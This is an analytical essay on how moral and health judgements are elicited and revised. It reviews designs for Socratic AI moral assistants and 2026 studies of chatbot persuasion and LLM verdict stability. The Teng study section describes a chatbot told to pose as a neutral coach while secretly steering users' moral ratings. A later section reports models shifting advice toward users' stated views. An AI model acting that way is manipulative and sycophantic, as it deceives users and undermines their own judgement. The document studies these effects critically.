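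Health professionals who met in Geneva in 1995 set weights for a number of conditions by answering questions called person trade-offs. They considered two for each condition:

1. You can extend the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year, or the lives of *N*₁ people with the condition by a year. How large must *N*₁ be for the two to be equally good?
2. You can extend the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year, or restore *N*₂ people with the condition to full health for a year. How large must *N*₂ be?

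To turn the answers into weights, the researchers treated a healthy year as worth 1 and a year with the condition as worth 1 − *w*. If the two options in the first question are equally good, then *N*₁(1 − *w*) = 1,000, and so

*w* = 1 − 1,000/*N*₁.

In the second question, each cure raises the value of a year from 1 − *w* to 1, a gain of *w*. If the options are equally good, then *N*₂*w* = 1,000, and so

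*w* = 1,000/*N*₂.

Suppose a panel member thinks that everyone has an equal claim to stay alive, so she answers 1,000 to the first question. She also thinks that it is worth curing the condition, though less urgent than saving lives, so she answers 5,000 to the second. The first formula gives a weight of 0 and the second gives 0.2. The procedure asked panel members to reconcile such results. These are some of the ways she could do it:

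| | *N*₁ | *N*₂ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original answers | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 and 0.2 |
| She changes only the first | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| She changes only the second | 1,000 | no number is large enough | 0 |
| She compromises | 1,111 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

If she changes the first answer, she has to say that extending 1,000 healthy lives is as good as extending the lives of 1,250 people with the condition. She would then have to save 1,000 healthy people over 1,200 disabled people. If she keeps the first answer, she has to say that no number of cures could match 1,000 extra years of healthy life, which means a cure is worth nothing. A compromise lowers the value of the cure and still counts a year of a disabled person's life for less than a year of a healthy person's.

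The numbers could be much larger than in this example. The study gave blindness a weight of about 0.6, so by the first formula, extending the lives of 1,000 sighted people would be as good as extending those of 2,500 blind people.

### Was there a conflict to correct?

Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected to this procedure in the *British Medical Journal* in 1999. Many people believe both that disabled people's lives are as worth saving as anyone else's and that it is good to cure disabilities. Panel members could not express both beliefs, because the procedure required them to give disabled people's years of life a lower value if they wanted to give any value to a cure.

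Their objection seems right about the logic. The two answers conflict only if the value of keeping someone alive for a year depends on how healthy the person will be during that year. The formulas assume this, because they use the same *w* for both questions. A panel member who rejects the assumption can answer 1,000 and 5,000 without contradicting herself. She wants good health for herself and others, but she doesn't think it gives anyone a stronger claim to be rescued.

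Defenders of the method can reply that the weights were meant to measure lost health, not to decide whom to save. A population with more blindness has less health, even if a blind person's life matters as much as anyone's. A statistic that adds up deaths and disabilities also needs both on one scale. This is a good defence of having weights, but a weaker one of the first question, because that question did ask the panel whom to save, and people who think about fairness when they answer such a question haven't misunderstood it.

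Another defence is that people's first answers to such unusual questions are unreliable. Someone who says 5,000 may not have thought about what it implies, and the researchers saw value in making the panel deliberate about this. The experiments with gambles give this defence some support, since people often recognise a mistake when they see two of their choices together. But participants in those experiments could drop the rule, while the panel members could change only their numbers and not the equation that connected them.

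The equation also has an argument in its favour. Suppose extending a disabled person's life by a year is worth 1, and curing her for that year is worth 0.2. Doing both then seems to be worth 1.2, which is more than extending a healthy person's life by a year, although either way one person gets one healthy year. The panel member can reply that she never agreed to add the two values, because one reflects a person's claim to be rescued and the other reflects how much better it is to be well. That reply is coherent, but it means the study can't use her answers in a statistic that depends on adding. Pointing out an inconsistency can't settle this ethical disagreement between her and the researchers.

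For the 2010 edition of the study, researchers instead mainly described two people with different health problems to members of the public and asked which person was healthier. Respondents could answer without saying whose life mattered more.

### Letting people withdraw an answer

Surveys based on the EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire, handle doubtful answers more gently. The questionnaire describes a person's health in terms of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. To find out how the public values states of health, interviewers ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If someone says seven, the state gets a value of 0.7.

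In the mid-2010s, the designers of the standard interview added a feedback step. After a respondent has valued a series of states, the screen lists them from best to worst according to her answers. She can flag any state that seems misplaced, but she doesn't give it a new value. Researchers commonly, but not always, leave out flagged answers when they estimate a country's values.

Suppose a respondent gave a value of 0.8 to a health state with severe pain and 0.6 to one that is the same except that the pain is moderate. When she sees the severe state ranked above the moderate one, she will probably notice the slip. Her answers break the rule that one state can't be better than another if it is worse in one way and no better in any other. Almost everyone accepts this rule, whereas many people would reject the assumption behind the Geneva panel's formulas. The interviewer doesn't need to tell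 her which answers conflict, because she looks for problems herself.

Flagging shows that a respondent doubts an answer, but not what she would say instead. People may also flag the health states they find hardest to judge, so excluding those answers could make public opinion look more settled than it is. A respondent who doesn't read the list carefully flags nothing, so her mistakes stay in the data.

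An assistant could also let its principal flag an answer. If she looks at her verdicts on the two refunds and says, "I'm not happy with what I said about the retailer," the assistant doesn't have to ask for a new verdict straight away. It should record the old one as doubtful and avoid acting on it where it can. But it can't discard her answer as easily as survey researchers, who have hundreds of other respondents. It has only one principal, so it will have to ask her again before the retailer's next mistake.

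### Who supplies the rule?

The Geneva panel's problem can also arise with refunds. Suppose the principal has decided that she must return £50 to a business whether it is a small shop or a large retailer. The assistant then asks whether she would rather prevent one small shop from losing £50 or ten large retailers from losing £50 each, and she chooses the shop. If the assistant assumes that her duty to return money depends on how much the loss hurts the business, it will conclude that her duty to repay the retailer is much weaker, and tell her that her answers conflict.

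The two answers conflict only if she shares the assumption that greater harm creates a greater duty. She may think that the retailer is owed its money just as much as the shop, even though it would suffer less without it. Like the similarity claim, this assumption is a moral premise she is entitled to reject, so the assistant should state it openly: "I was assuming that you owe people more when they would miss the money more. Do you agree?" This matters particularly when an assistant calculates the conflict from a formula, because the principal can't see the assumption in the two answers it shows her.

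The assistant could also ask her which principles she accepts before looking for conflicts, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. But their participants chose from a list the researchers had written, and the assistant would write the list too. Decoys are also less useful for moral principles. Someone who accepts the reverse of a standard rule about lotteries is probably confused or just agreeing, because the reverse is absurd, but a person could reasonably hold the reverse of "the size of a business makes no difference." The assistant can offer that principle and its reverse at different points in the conversation. If she accepts both, it can't rely on her agreement to either.

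We can't infer from these experiments' percentages how often people would revise moral verdicts. A participant who chooses the wrong lottery loses a few cents or dollars, and if she prefers to keep breaking a rule, that mostly affects her. When the principal revises a verdict about a refund, someone else may lose money that is theirs. The rules about lotteries are also mostly formal and apply whatever a person wants, whereas the claim that two cases are similar is itself a moral claim. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust revised choices more because participants have strictly more information when they revise, but in a moral conversation some of that new information may be the assistant's opinion.

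The placebos in the retirement study are easier for an assistant to adopt. If the assistant shows the principal two of her answers only when they conflict, she will soon learn that a request to compare answers means she has done something wrong. The assistant can avoid this by sometimes asking her to compare answers that already agree, and by using the same wording each time.

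## Proposals for AI assistants that question a person's moral views

Several philosophers have proposed AI assistants that would question people about their moral views, much as the assistant questions the principal about her refunds. Most of these philosophers want to help people reason better or live up to their own values. An assistant that acts for someone only needs to know what that person thinks, but the same choices arise about who picks the cases, who judges them to be alike, and who decides what to change.

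### The Socratic assistant

An AI adviser could ask people for their values once and then recommend actions that fit those values. Julian Savulescu proposed versions of this with Hannah Maslen and with Alberto Giubilini. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that such an adviser leaves people little to do except accept or reject its advice, and gives them no reason to question their initial values. For example, if the principal ranked honesty above thrift at the start, the adviser would tell her to return the retailer's £50 without ever asking what she thinks about retailers.

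Their own assistant starts without a list of values. The person, who has "the first and the final word", proposes an answer to a moral problem. The assistant then checks her facts, asks what she means by her words, looks for faulty reasoning and tells her about positions she may not know. It also warns her when she is too tired or hungry to decide well.

When the assistant finds a conflict, it might ask one of Lara and Deckers's sample questions, "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" An assistant that opens with this question has already decided for the person that the cases are alike. Asking "Do you see a difference between these cases?" would let her decide.

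They also want the assistant to look for conflicts between a person's reasons. If someone defends one act because it makes everyone happier, and another because it respects a person whatever the effect on happiness, they want the assistant to ask for a further criterion that reconciles the two. This demands more than consistency, because someone can care about both happiness and respect, weigh them case by case and never contradict herself. If pressed to name one ultimate criterion, she may settle for a rule that is easy to state and drop a concern she still has.

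Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends this kind of assistant as a way to increase autonomy, by which he means acting on values one identifies with after reflection. When the assistant points out a possible error, the person either explains why it isn't one or revises her position. If she explains, she can keep both verdicts by naming a difference between the cases. Lara doesn't mention a third option, admitting the conflict and leaving it unresolved.

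To protect the user from undue influence, Lara wants the assistant to be neutral about values and committed only to good procedure, such as consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts. Users should be able to stop at any time and ask where its information comes from. The assistant should not look like a person or an animal, or imitate the user's emotions. The earlier paper had suggested that matching the user's personality and mood would increase trust, but Lara changed his mind about imitating emotions.

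Neutrality is harder to achieve than this list suggests. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) doubts that any Socratic assistant could be fully open about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. An assistant that asks how much a loss hurts the payer, but never who owns the money, favours one view of refunds even if it states no opinion.

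### Pointing at the window

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) argues that artificial moral advisers should inspire people to think, not act as authorities. It illustrates the difference with two ways of letting someone know that it is raining. If you tell them, their belief depends on your reliability, but if you point at the window, they can see for themselves.

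Proponents give three main reasons for an AI assistant to question people's moral views instead of telling them what is right. People who know only that something is wrong, and not why, often can't judge new cases. People who leave moral thinking to others contribute nothing to their community's effort to get morality right. And people develop good character partly through practice, which they miss when they follow instructions.

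These are reasons for wanting the principal to become a better moral thinker, but the first also matters to an assistant that doesn't have this aim. If she says that she must return the retailer's money only because the assistant told her so, her answer repeats the assistant's opinion and gives no evidence of what she thinks about a bank.

Landes and colleagues point out that a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is really an instruction. But a blunt claim that steak is right because it gives the most pleasure can make someone examine a reason she had never put into words, provided she treats the claim as something to think about. So how good an adviser is depends partly on the user's attitude, which its designer can influence but not control.

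Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic design but worry more about trust than its inventors, Lara and Deckers, do. Lara and Deckers expect people to trust a machine more than a human teacher and to find its arguments more persuasive. They see this as an advantage, but the same trust could lead people to defer to the machine. Users need to think the assistant's questions are worth answering without regarding it as a moral expert, and only experiments can show how often they do.

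### Judgements that survive further questions

The designs so far don't specify when the assistant should stop asking. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes a standard based on what he calls erotetic (question-based) equilibrium. A judgement is in this equilibrium if the person would still make it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. She doesn't have to consider them all, just as someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether there is better company at another table.

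On this account, a changed view can be the person's own even if someone else's question prompted the change, as long as the question helped her towards a judgement that would survive reflection. A question can also lead a person away from such a judgement. Koralus imagines a hurried customer who would normally order fish and vegetables, and would still choose them after careful thought. A banner about today's most popular dishes removes none of his options, but it makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something else.

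Koralus thinks the appropriate range of questions comes from communities of people who care about the truth of a subject and have learned which questions matter. He calls such a set of questions an inquiry complex, and wants users to choose which communities their assistant draws on. He compares the assistant to a philosophy tutor. The tutor's own view guides which questions the student hears, but the tutor doesn't try to win the student over. Tutor and student can end up disagreeing, each with a stable view. To protect users further, Koralus wants them to control the assistant's settings, keep their conversations private and have competing assistants to choose from.

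A drawback of letting people control the questions is that they can choose communities that never ask them anything awkward. The standard is also hard to check. If one in ten of the relevant questions would change the principal's mind, and the assistant picks ten at random, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them will. The test is tougher if the assistant starts with the questions most likely to change her mind.

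Stability doesn't remove the problem of order either. In the earlier example with three refunds, the principal's two opposite final positions were both stable under the questions she was asked.

### Co-reasoning and the anchoring problem

Lang proposes a personal adviser that uses what its user says and does to build two models, one of her as she is and one of the person she wants to be. It then recommends whatever seems most likely to make her more like that person. If the user tends to keep small overpayments but has said that she wants to be scrupulous about money, the adviser would advise her to return £50 that a retailer had overpaid her.

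She might reply that this isn't the person she wants to be. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- The models were wrong about her.
- They were right, but her values have changed.
- They are still right, and she is denying it, either because she doesn't know herself well or because living up to her values has become a nuisance.

He calls the resulting difficulty the anchoring problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds on to the values the user started with, and may ignore a real change in them. One that "chases the horizon" follows whatever she says now, and may help her make excuses. He thinks advice should always lead from her present self to the self she aspires to, so the adviser doesn't have to choose between them. The difficulty is that her aspiration can also change, and she may misdescribe it.

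His solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. If the adviser doubts what the user says about herself, it must explain why. She must give more support for a sudden, large and poorly motivated change in her values than for a small one with an obvious cause. She only has to show that her values have changed, not that the new ones are better. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits.

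The evidence will often be unclear. "I never thought that" suggests that the models were wrong, and "I no longer think that" suggests a real change, but people can say either as an excuse. Lang adds that a sense of having betrayed oneself points to weakness of will, while feeling estranged from an old aspiration points to a real change. He admits that Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, although he is doing the right thing. People also often feel uneasy when a questioner points out an inconsistency, so an adviser that challenges someone may cause the unease it then treats as a sign of weakness.

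Waiting is reasonable for an adviser, since the user can ignore its advice. It is riskier for an assistant that handles money, because leaving the models unchanged would mean acting on a view that the principal has just disowned. Such an assistant could treat her general views separately from her instructions. It can take weeks to decide what she thinks about large firms in general, but if she tells it on Wednesday not to send the £50, it should hold the payment. It should also ask her before acting on her aspirations at all. Lang has in mind people who choose an adviser to help them live by their values, and someone who wanted help with her accounts may never have asked for that.

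Lang thinks the principal could not set the adviser's standard for accepting changes. If she revised the standard, the adviser would have to approve the revision under the old standard, which would then lose its authority. This problem seems less serious than he suggests, since clubs use their existing rules to change how their rules are amended. But it is a reason to record which standard applied when she made each revision.

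He also worries that a user may believe whatever the adviser tells her about herself, and then change to fit the description. He would therefore have the adviser communicate in plain text and avoid playing on her emotions or biases, unless she asks for a stronger approach.

The proposals differ most in how they divide the work between the assistant and the person. They contain little about pairs of cases, so the middle column is partly based on how each would handle contradictions in general.

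| | Who picks the cases or questions | Who says that cases are alike | Who decides on the revision | What protects autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic assistant (Lara and Deckers; Lara) | The person brings the problem and the assistant picks the questions | Usually the assistant, though the person can disagree | The person | Neutrality about values, no emotional appeals, sources on request |
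| Inspiring adviser (Landes and colleagues) | Either | The person, after a prompt | The person | She weighs what it says and doesn't simply obey |
| Stable judgements (Koralus) | The assistant, from questions developed by communities she chooses | The person, through her answers | The person | Privacy, control over settings, a choice of assistants |
| Co-reasoning (Lang) | The person brings decisions and the adviser picks discrepancies | The adviser, which must give reasons | The person, but the adviser decides whether to update its models | Each side gives reasons, and decisions stay with her |

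### How an algorithm picks the next question

In all these designs, the assistant helps choose the questions. Computer scientists have a standard method for automating this choice, called active learning, in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to select the next question expected to provide the most information. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this method works for moral views.

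They assume that a person gives each case *x* a score *u*(*x*) and prefers *x* to *x*′ exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*x*′). The algorithm shows her a pair, records her choice, finds the scoring rule that best fits all her choices and picks another pair. One method picks the pair for which the current rule's prediction is least certain. Another, Bayesian method keeps track of many possible rules and picks a pair on which they disagree.

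A simplified example with refunds shows both the appeal and the danger. In it, 15 businesses are ranked from smallest to largest, and the principal would repay every business up to some size and none above it. There are 16 possible cut-offs, counting "repay none" and "repay all". An algorithm that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs only four questions to find the right one.

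Her real cut-off is business 5, but when the algorithm starts with business 8, she says by mistake that she would repay it. The algorithm then restricts its questions to larger businesses. For 12, 10 and 9, she correctly says that she would keep the money. The result is that she would repay businesses 1 to 8, which is wrong about 6, 7 and 8. None of her last three answers could expose the mistake, but a randomly chosen question about business 6 or 7 could have.

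Keswani and colleagues identify three assumptions: that answers contain little noise, that preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, and that the algorithm searches for the right kind of rule. The example breaks the first. The third fails if the principal really cares whether staff pay for the error, because an algorithm that only uses size will keep refining a cut-off she doesn't have.

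The researchers tested the assumptions on simulated people, comparing active learning with random questions:

| What went wrong | How active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences changed after some questions | With few case details, the Bayesian method recovered and did better. With many details and a drastic change, both methods did about as well or worse |
| The algorithm looked for the wrong kind of rule | About the same when the mismatch was large |
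| Answers varied more on close calls | The Bayesian method still did better |
| The person's priorities varied at random | Better only when the variation was small |

Active learning can therefore reduce the number of questions needed when a person's views are fairly settled and the designer has correctly guessed their form. An assistant that points out conflicts relies on the person's views changing, so it is likely to face the first problem in the table. Simulated people also have definite preferences, even when these change, whereas a real person may have no view until someone asks.

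The algorithm can steer the result without anyone intending it. It concentrates on close calls, where answers are least reliable. It also chooses each question based on earlier answers, so one mistaken answer affects everything that follows. The answers may be of limited use to a different model, because the algorithm chose the questions to suit its own model. An assistant could set aside perhaps one question in five for cases picked at random, and repeat some early questions later. It could also ask what else matters, which might reveal the principal's concern for the staff.

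### A record the assistant could keep

A list of current verdicts would hide most of what matters in these designs. For the two refunds, a fuller record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original verdicts | Small shop: "I must give it back." Large retailer: "I may keep it." Fairly sure of both |
| Wording and order | Exact text of both questions. Shop first, retailer a few questions later, then both together |
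| How the assistant chose the cases | It suspected a conflict and picked the pair to test it |
| Similarity claim | "Size is beside the point." Her words, after the assistant asked whether she saw a difference |
| Revision and reason | She must repay the retailer too: "I'd be keeping money that I know belongs to someone else." |
| Scope | Mistaken refunds of about £50 from businesses. She has not considered banks or larger sums |
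| Later checks | Same verdict after three weeks. Not yet asked about a government department |
| Does the conflict remain? | No |

The assistant can ask her how widely she means her reason to apply. Until she answers, it should treat any amount much larger than £50 as a new question.

The last entry should allow for more than yes or no, such as "she named a difference", "she can't give up either verdict" or "she hasn't decided whether the cases are alike". The assistant should also label its guesses. If it predicts that she would repay a hotel, and the prediction ends up among her verdicts, it may later present the prediction to her as something she said.

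A user should be able to read and correct the record an assistant keeps about her. Lara would let users ask where an assistant's information comes from, and this seems at least as important when the information is about the users themselves.

### When the conflict remains and a decision is due

Now imagine that the principal agrees that the two refunds are alike but can't give up either of her original verdicts. Then a bank credits £40,000 to her account by mistake and wants a reply by Friday. (The bank may have a legal right to the money, and the assistant should tell her so.)

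The assistant can ask again, which helps if she has a settled view but sometimes misreports it. If each answer has a 10% chance of error, the majority of three independent answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if she is torn, a third answer only breaks the tie by chance. She also now has £40,000 to gain, which she didn't when the questions were hypothetical. If she becomes more lenient only after the money arrives, the assistant should show her what she said before and let her decide whether anything else has changed.

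It can also look for an option that both verdicts allow. Here there is one, because someone who *may* keep money may also return it. Such an option exists whenever one verdict requires an act and the other merely permits leaving it undone. However, an assistant that always chose this option would always follow the stricter verdict, at the principal's expense. Returning £40,000 is also hard to undo. Until Friday, the assistant could move the money to a separate account and spend none of it, so the money could still be kept or returned.

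Sometimes no option fits both verdicts. She may have said that she must report one colleague's inflated expenses but that it would be wrong to report another's, and then agreed that the two cases are alike. When a third colleague does the same, the assistant can't follow both verdicts. It also can't wait for long. If the accounts close on Friday, waiting past then amounts to not reporting.

In that situation the assistant should return the decision to the person. One reason Lang gives, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, is that in some hard choices neither option is better, and the person makes one of them worth choosing by committing herself to it. An assistant that predicted her choice and acted on it would deprive her of the chance to make that commitment, even if the prediction was right.

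When an assistant hands a decision back to its principal, she needs to see both of her verdicts in her own words, her reason for each, the facts that are still missing, the deadline, and which options she could reverse later. She also needs to know what will happen if she doesn't reply. That default may determine the outcome, so she should choose it in advance, while nothing is at stake. If she never chose one and the assistant can't reach her, it should take the option that is easiest to undo and tell her as soon as it can.

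The assistant shouldn't automatically mark the conflict as resolved, whatever she decides by Friday. She may have returned the £40,000 because the bank was pressing her, and she may still not know what she thinks about the retailer.

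## What conversations with language models do to people's moral judgements

Philosophers' designs for Socratic assistants are mostly still proposals, but people already discuss moral questions with chatbots that run on language models (AI systems trained to produce text). Researchers have begun to measure how these conversations affect people's answers. They have also tested how stable the models' own moral judgements are, which matters if an assistant is to suggest that the principal's two refunds are alike.

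### A chatbot that asked for reasons while it steered

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people in Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. They read eight short descriptions of questionable behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a judge takes a criminal case although the defendant is a friend. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

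In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's rating. It steered the person towards leniency if their first rating was above 5 and towards strictness if it was below 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four conversations, which were the control condition, the chatbot talked about harmless topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

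The steering would have been hard to spot. The researchers described the chatbot in its instructions as an ethics coach with a "neutral position". They told it to restate the event without judging it, ask for the person's reasons, offer a comparison and end each turn with a question. It was never to reveal its direction or ask anyone to change a rating. To steer people who had judged an act harshly, it was to bring up considerations like pressure on the wrongdoer and the chance to put matters right. To steer people who had been lenient, it was to bring up foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role.

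An assistant could do the same with refunds. If the principal says she must return the retailer's £50, it could ask whether such a large firm would notice the loss. If she says she may keep the money, it could ask who gets the blame when the accounts don't balance. Both questions are fair, but an assistant that chooses between them according to her answer is, even if it asks politely, pressing her to change it.

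These were the average immorality ratings of the people who completed all three rounds:

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Steered towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because the others never rated a steered act below 5. Ratings rose by 1.25 points when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell by half a point when it argued for leniency. Neither average crossed the midpoint, so the typical change was in degree. The averages don't show how many people reversed a verdict.

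The control condition can't show how much of the change came from steering, because people who talked about cats and dogs didn't spend those five minutes thinking about the manager or the judge. Thinking carefully about an act might moderate an extreme rating even if the chatbot wasn't steering. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a third condition in which the chatbot discussed the act and raised considerations on both sides.

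### Did the shift last, and did people notice?

According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The ratings moved slightly further, but the extra movement could easily be due to chance. Whether the original shift lasted is also less certain than it looks, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would also move ratings in that direction.

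Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by examining high and low ratings separately in the control condition. Neither changed reliably during the five-minute conversation, so regression doesn't explain the immediate shift. By the follow-up, however, the high control ratings had fallen too. The researchers point out that the steered ratings, which had already dropped, did not fall much further, and they conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the control ratings may have fallen just as far overall by then. Comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both conditions would show whether they had, but neither of the researchers' two checks does this.

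Their overall measure of persuasion has a related problem. In the steered conversations, it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive, but in the control condition it counts only increases as positive. If a rating slips from 8 to 7 by chance, that adds 12.5% to the score in a conversation steered towards a lower rating and subtracts 12.5% in a control conversation. Noise alone could therefore produce a difference between the conditions. The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can change moral ratings immediately, and weaker evidence that the change lasts two weeks.

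The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that people gave similar answers after both kinds of conversation when asked how likeable and how convincing the chatbot was. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still like it.

Punishment ratings changed less consistently. Overall, they moved slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the conversation, but two weeks later they no longer differed from the control condition. People can apparently come to think worse of an act without wanting it punished more harshly. If an assistant asks the principal how wrong it would be to keep £50, her answer may therefore change even though she still wants the same thing done, so the assistant should ask about the decision it will have to carry out.

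### When the AI only asks for supporting arguments

*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. An AI held a "Socratic dialogue" with participants, prompting them to state arguments for their own position on a contested US policy. People with extreme positions became more moderate.

The first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, compared the dialogue with writing a reflective paragraph, getting an AI's help with managing emotions, and having an AI correct one's grammar. Extreme positions moderated more after the dialogue than after the other activities. The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again moderated them, most of all on abortion, where supporters of the two parties had initially agreed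 most. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Their views on issues they had not discussed hardly changed, and only some of the effects remained a month later.

*Beyond argumentation* analysed the conversations and found that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, although the AI had prompted them for arguments on their own side. The quality of the arguments did not explain the moderation. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered an experiment on the same gun question with similar comparison groups, but described the dialogue as a way to foster more coherent arguments.

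In the Swedish choice blindness study, by contrast, people who gave reasons for a false answer shifted their views further towards it. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that asking for reasons can strengthen or weaken a view. An assistant that asks the principal to explain her verdict on the retailer can't easily predict which effect the question will have.

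Moderation isn't always an improvement. Suppose the principal firmly believes she must return other people's money whatever the amount, and after a thoughtful conversation she says it depends. She may have noticed something she had overlooked, or she may have backed away from a sound conviction because she couldn't defend it on demand. The effect in the Stanford experiments was concentrated among people who started with little confidence, had little contact with the other party and were easily swayed by cues from political leaders. Low initial confidence should worry an assistant most, because the assistant tends to ask about cases the principal has never thought through.

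Participants felt as much in control of their opinions after the dialogue as after the other activities. The author takes this as a sign that the AI preserved their autonomy. The result is somewhat reassuring, but people who don't notice an influence will also report feeling in control.

### Going along with an AI's answer

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied a blunter kind of influence, in which people hear an answer before giving their own. They adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, which tested whether a participant would go along with a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer. In the new study, 165 people in Russia judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In 12 of them, the answers they heard first went against what people there usually say.

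One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. A second group heard an "AI", which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, answer each dilemma. A third group heard it also give a sentence or two of justification, such as a reference to minimising harm. A control group answered without any influence.

The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did (scores of 1.23 and 1.12, where a lower score means more conformity). The AI that gave only answers had less influence (1.56). In interviews, participants who heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as a "soulless machine" or as not yet properly trained. Those who heard its reasons often described it as knowledgeable about ethics, and some still felt the decision had been entirely theirs.

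The scores are open to some doubt. They measure how far people's answers were from a reference set, which the paper describes as the control group's answers. If that description is right, a low score should mean that people answered much as they would have alone, which is the opposite of conformity. The reported ranking makes sense only if the reference set was the answers that the actors and the AI gave.

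Participants also wrote down a private answer after speaking. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it gave none. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people agreed with other humans outwardly but changed their minds when the AI gave reasons. This is possible, but people also have little reason to hide disagreement from a machine. Spoken and written answers matched most closely in the group that the AI influenced least, so a match doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The study had no later session to check whether the answers lasted.

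The result about reasons, if it holds up, complicates the advice to make an assistant explain itself. Saying "I think these two refunds are alike, because in both you'd be keeping someone else's money" is more honest than asserting the similarity without a reason, and it gives the principal something to argue with, but it may also be harder for her to resist. The assistant can reduce this risk by asking whether she thinks the cases are alike before giving its own view.

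### Do the models' own verdicts stay the same?

Before an assistant can point out a conflict, it has to pick two cases that seem alike. Three studies from 2026 bear on whether language models can do this well. They tested the more basic ability to give the same verdict on a dilemma when only an irrelevant detail changes, and none asked a model to compare two cases.

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests using 48,000 simulated conversations with the large language models (LLMs) Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The conversations covered 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer, each with one reason for an action and one against it. Another model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample, its scores exactly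 matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

The models did well in some respects. Small talk about the weather didn't affect their advice, and relevant new facts usually did. But none of the four passed every test:

- **Order:** When the researchers swapped the two reasons, the advice switched between recommending the action and advising against it in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to favour whichever reason came last, mainly when the reasons arrived in separate messages.
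- **Length:** Giving both reasons in one message instead of two reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases.
- **The user's opinion:** When the simulated user said at the start what they thought they should do, the GPT and Gemini models moved towards that view by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude showed no significant shift.

Some of the reversals may be noise. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, but this doesn't remove all variation, and they couldn't repeat the conversations with more random seeds because of the cost. Noise wouldn't produce a consistent tilt toward the last reason, though, so order also had a real effect.

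The shift towards the user's opinion is small but troublesome for an assistant. Tennant and colleagues found that models changed their justifications as well as their advice, and often used language that excused what the user already wanted to do. If the principal says that size makes the retailer different, such a model may produce a good argument that size matters, but it might have argued the opposite if she had said that size was irrelevant. Its agreement would then not help her tell whether her distinction was an insight or an excuse.

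### How the wording of a case changes the verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) tested four slightly older models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or said they couldn't tell. The researchers then changed how the story was told or how they asked for the verdict.

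| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None: the same question again | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A short remark meant to sway the model | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |
| The explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| No request for a verdict, only the story | 55.0% |

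Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again. Telling the same story from another point of view made a much bigger difference, especially in the third person. The rewritten stories also left out the forum's jargon and came with matching instructions, so point of view may not be the only cause. The last figure is the least certain, because the models replied with general advice, which another model had to sort into verdicts. Human annotators agreed on how to sort such replies only 66% of the time.

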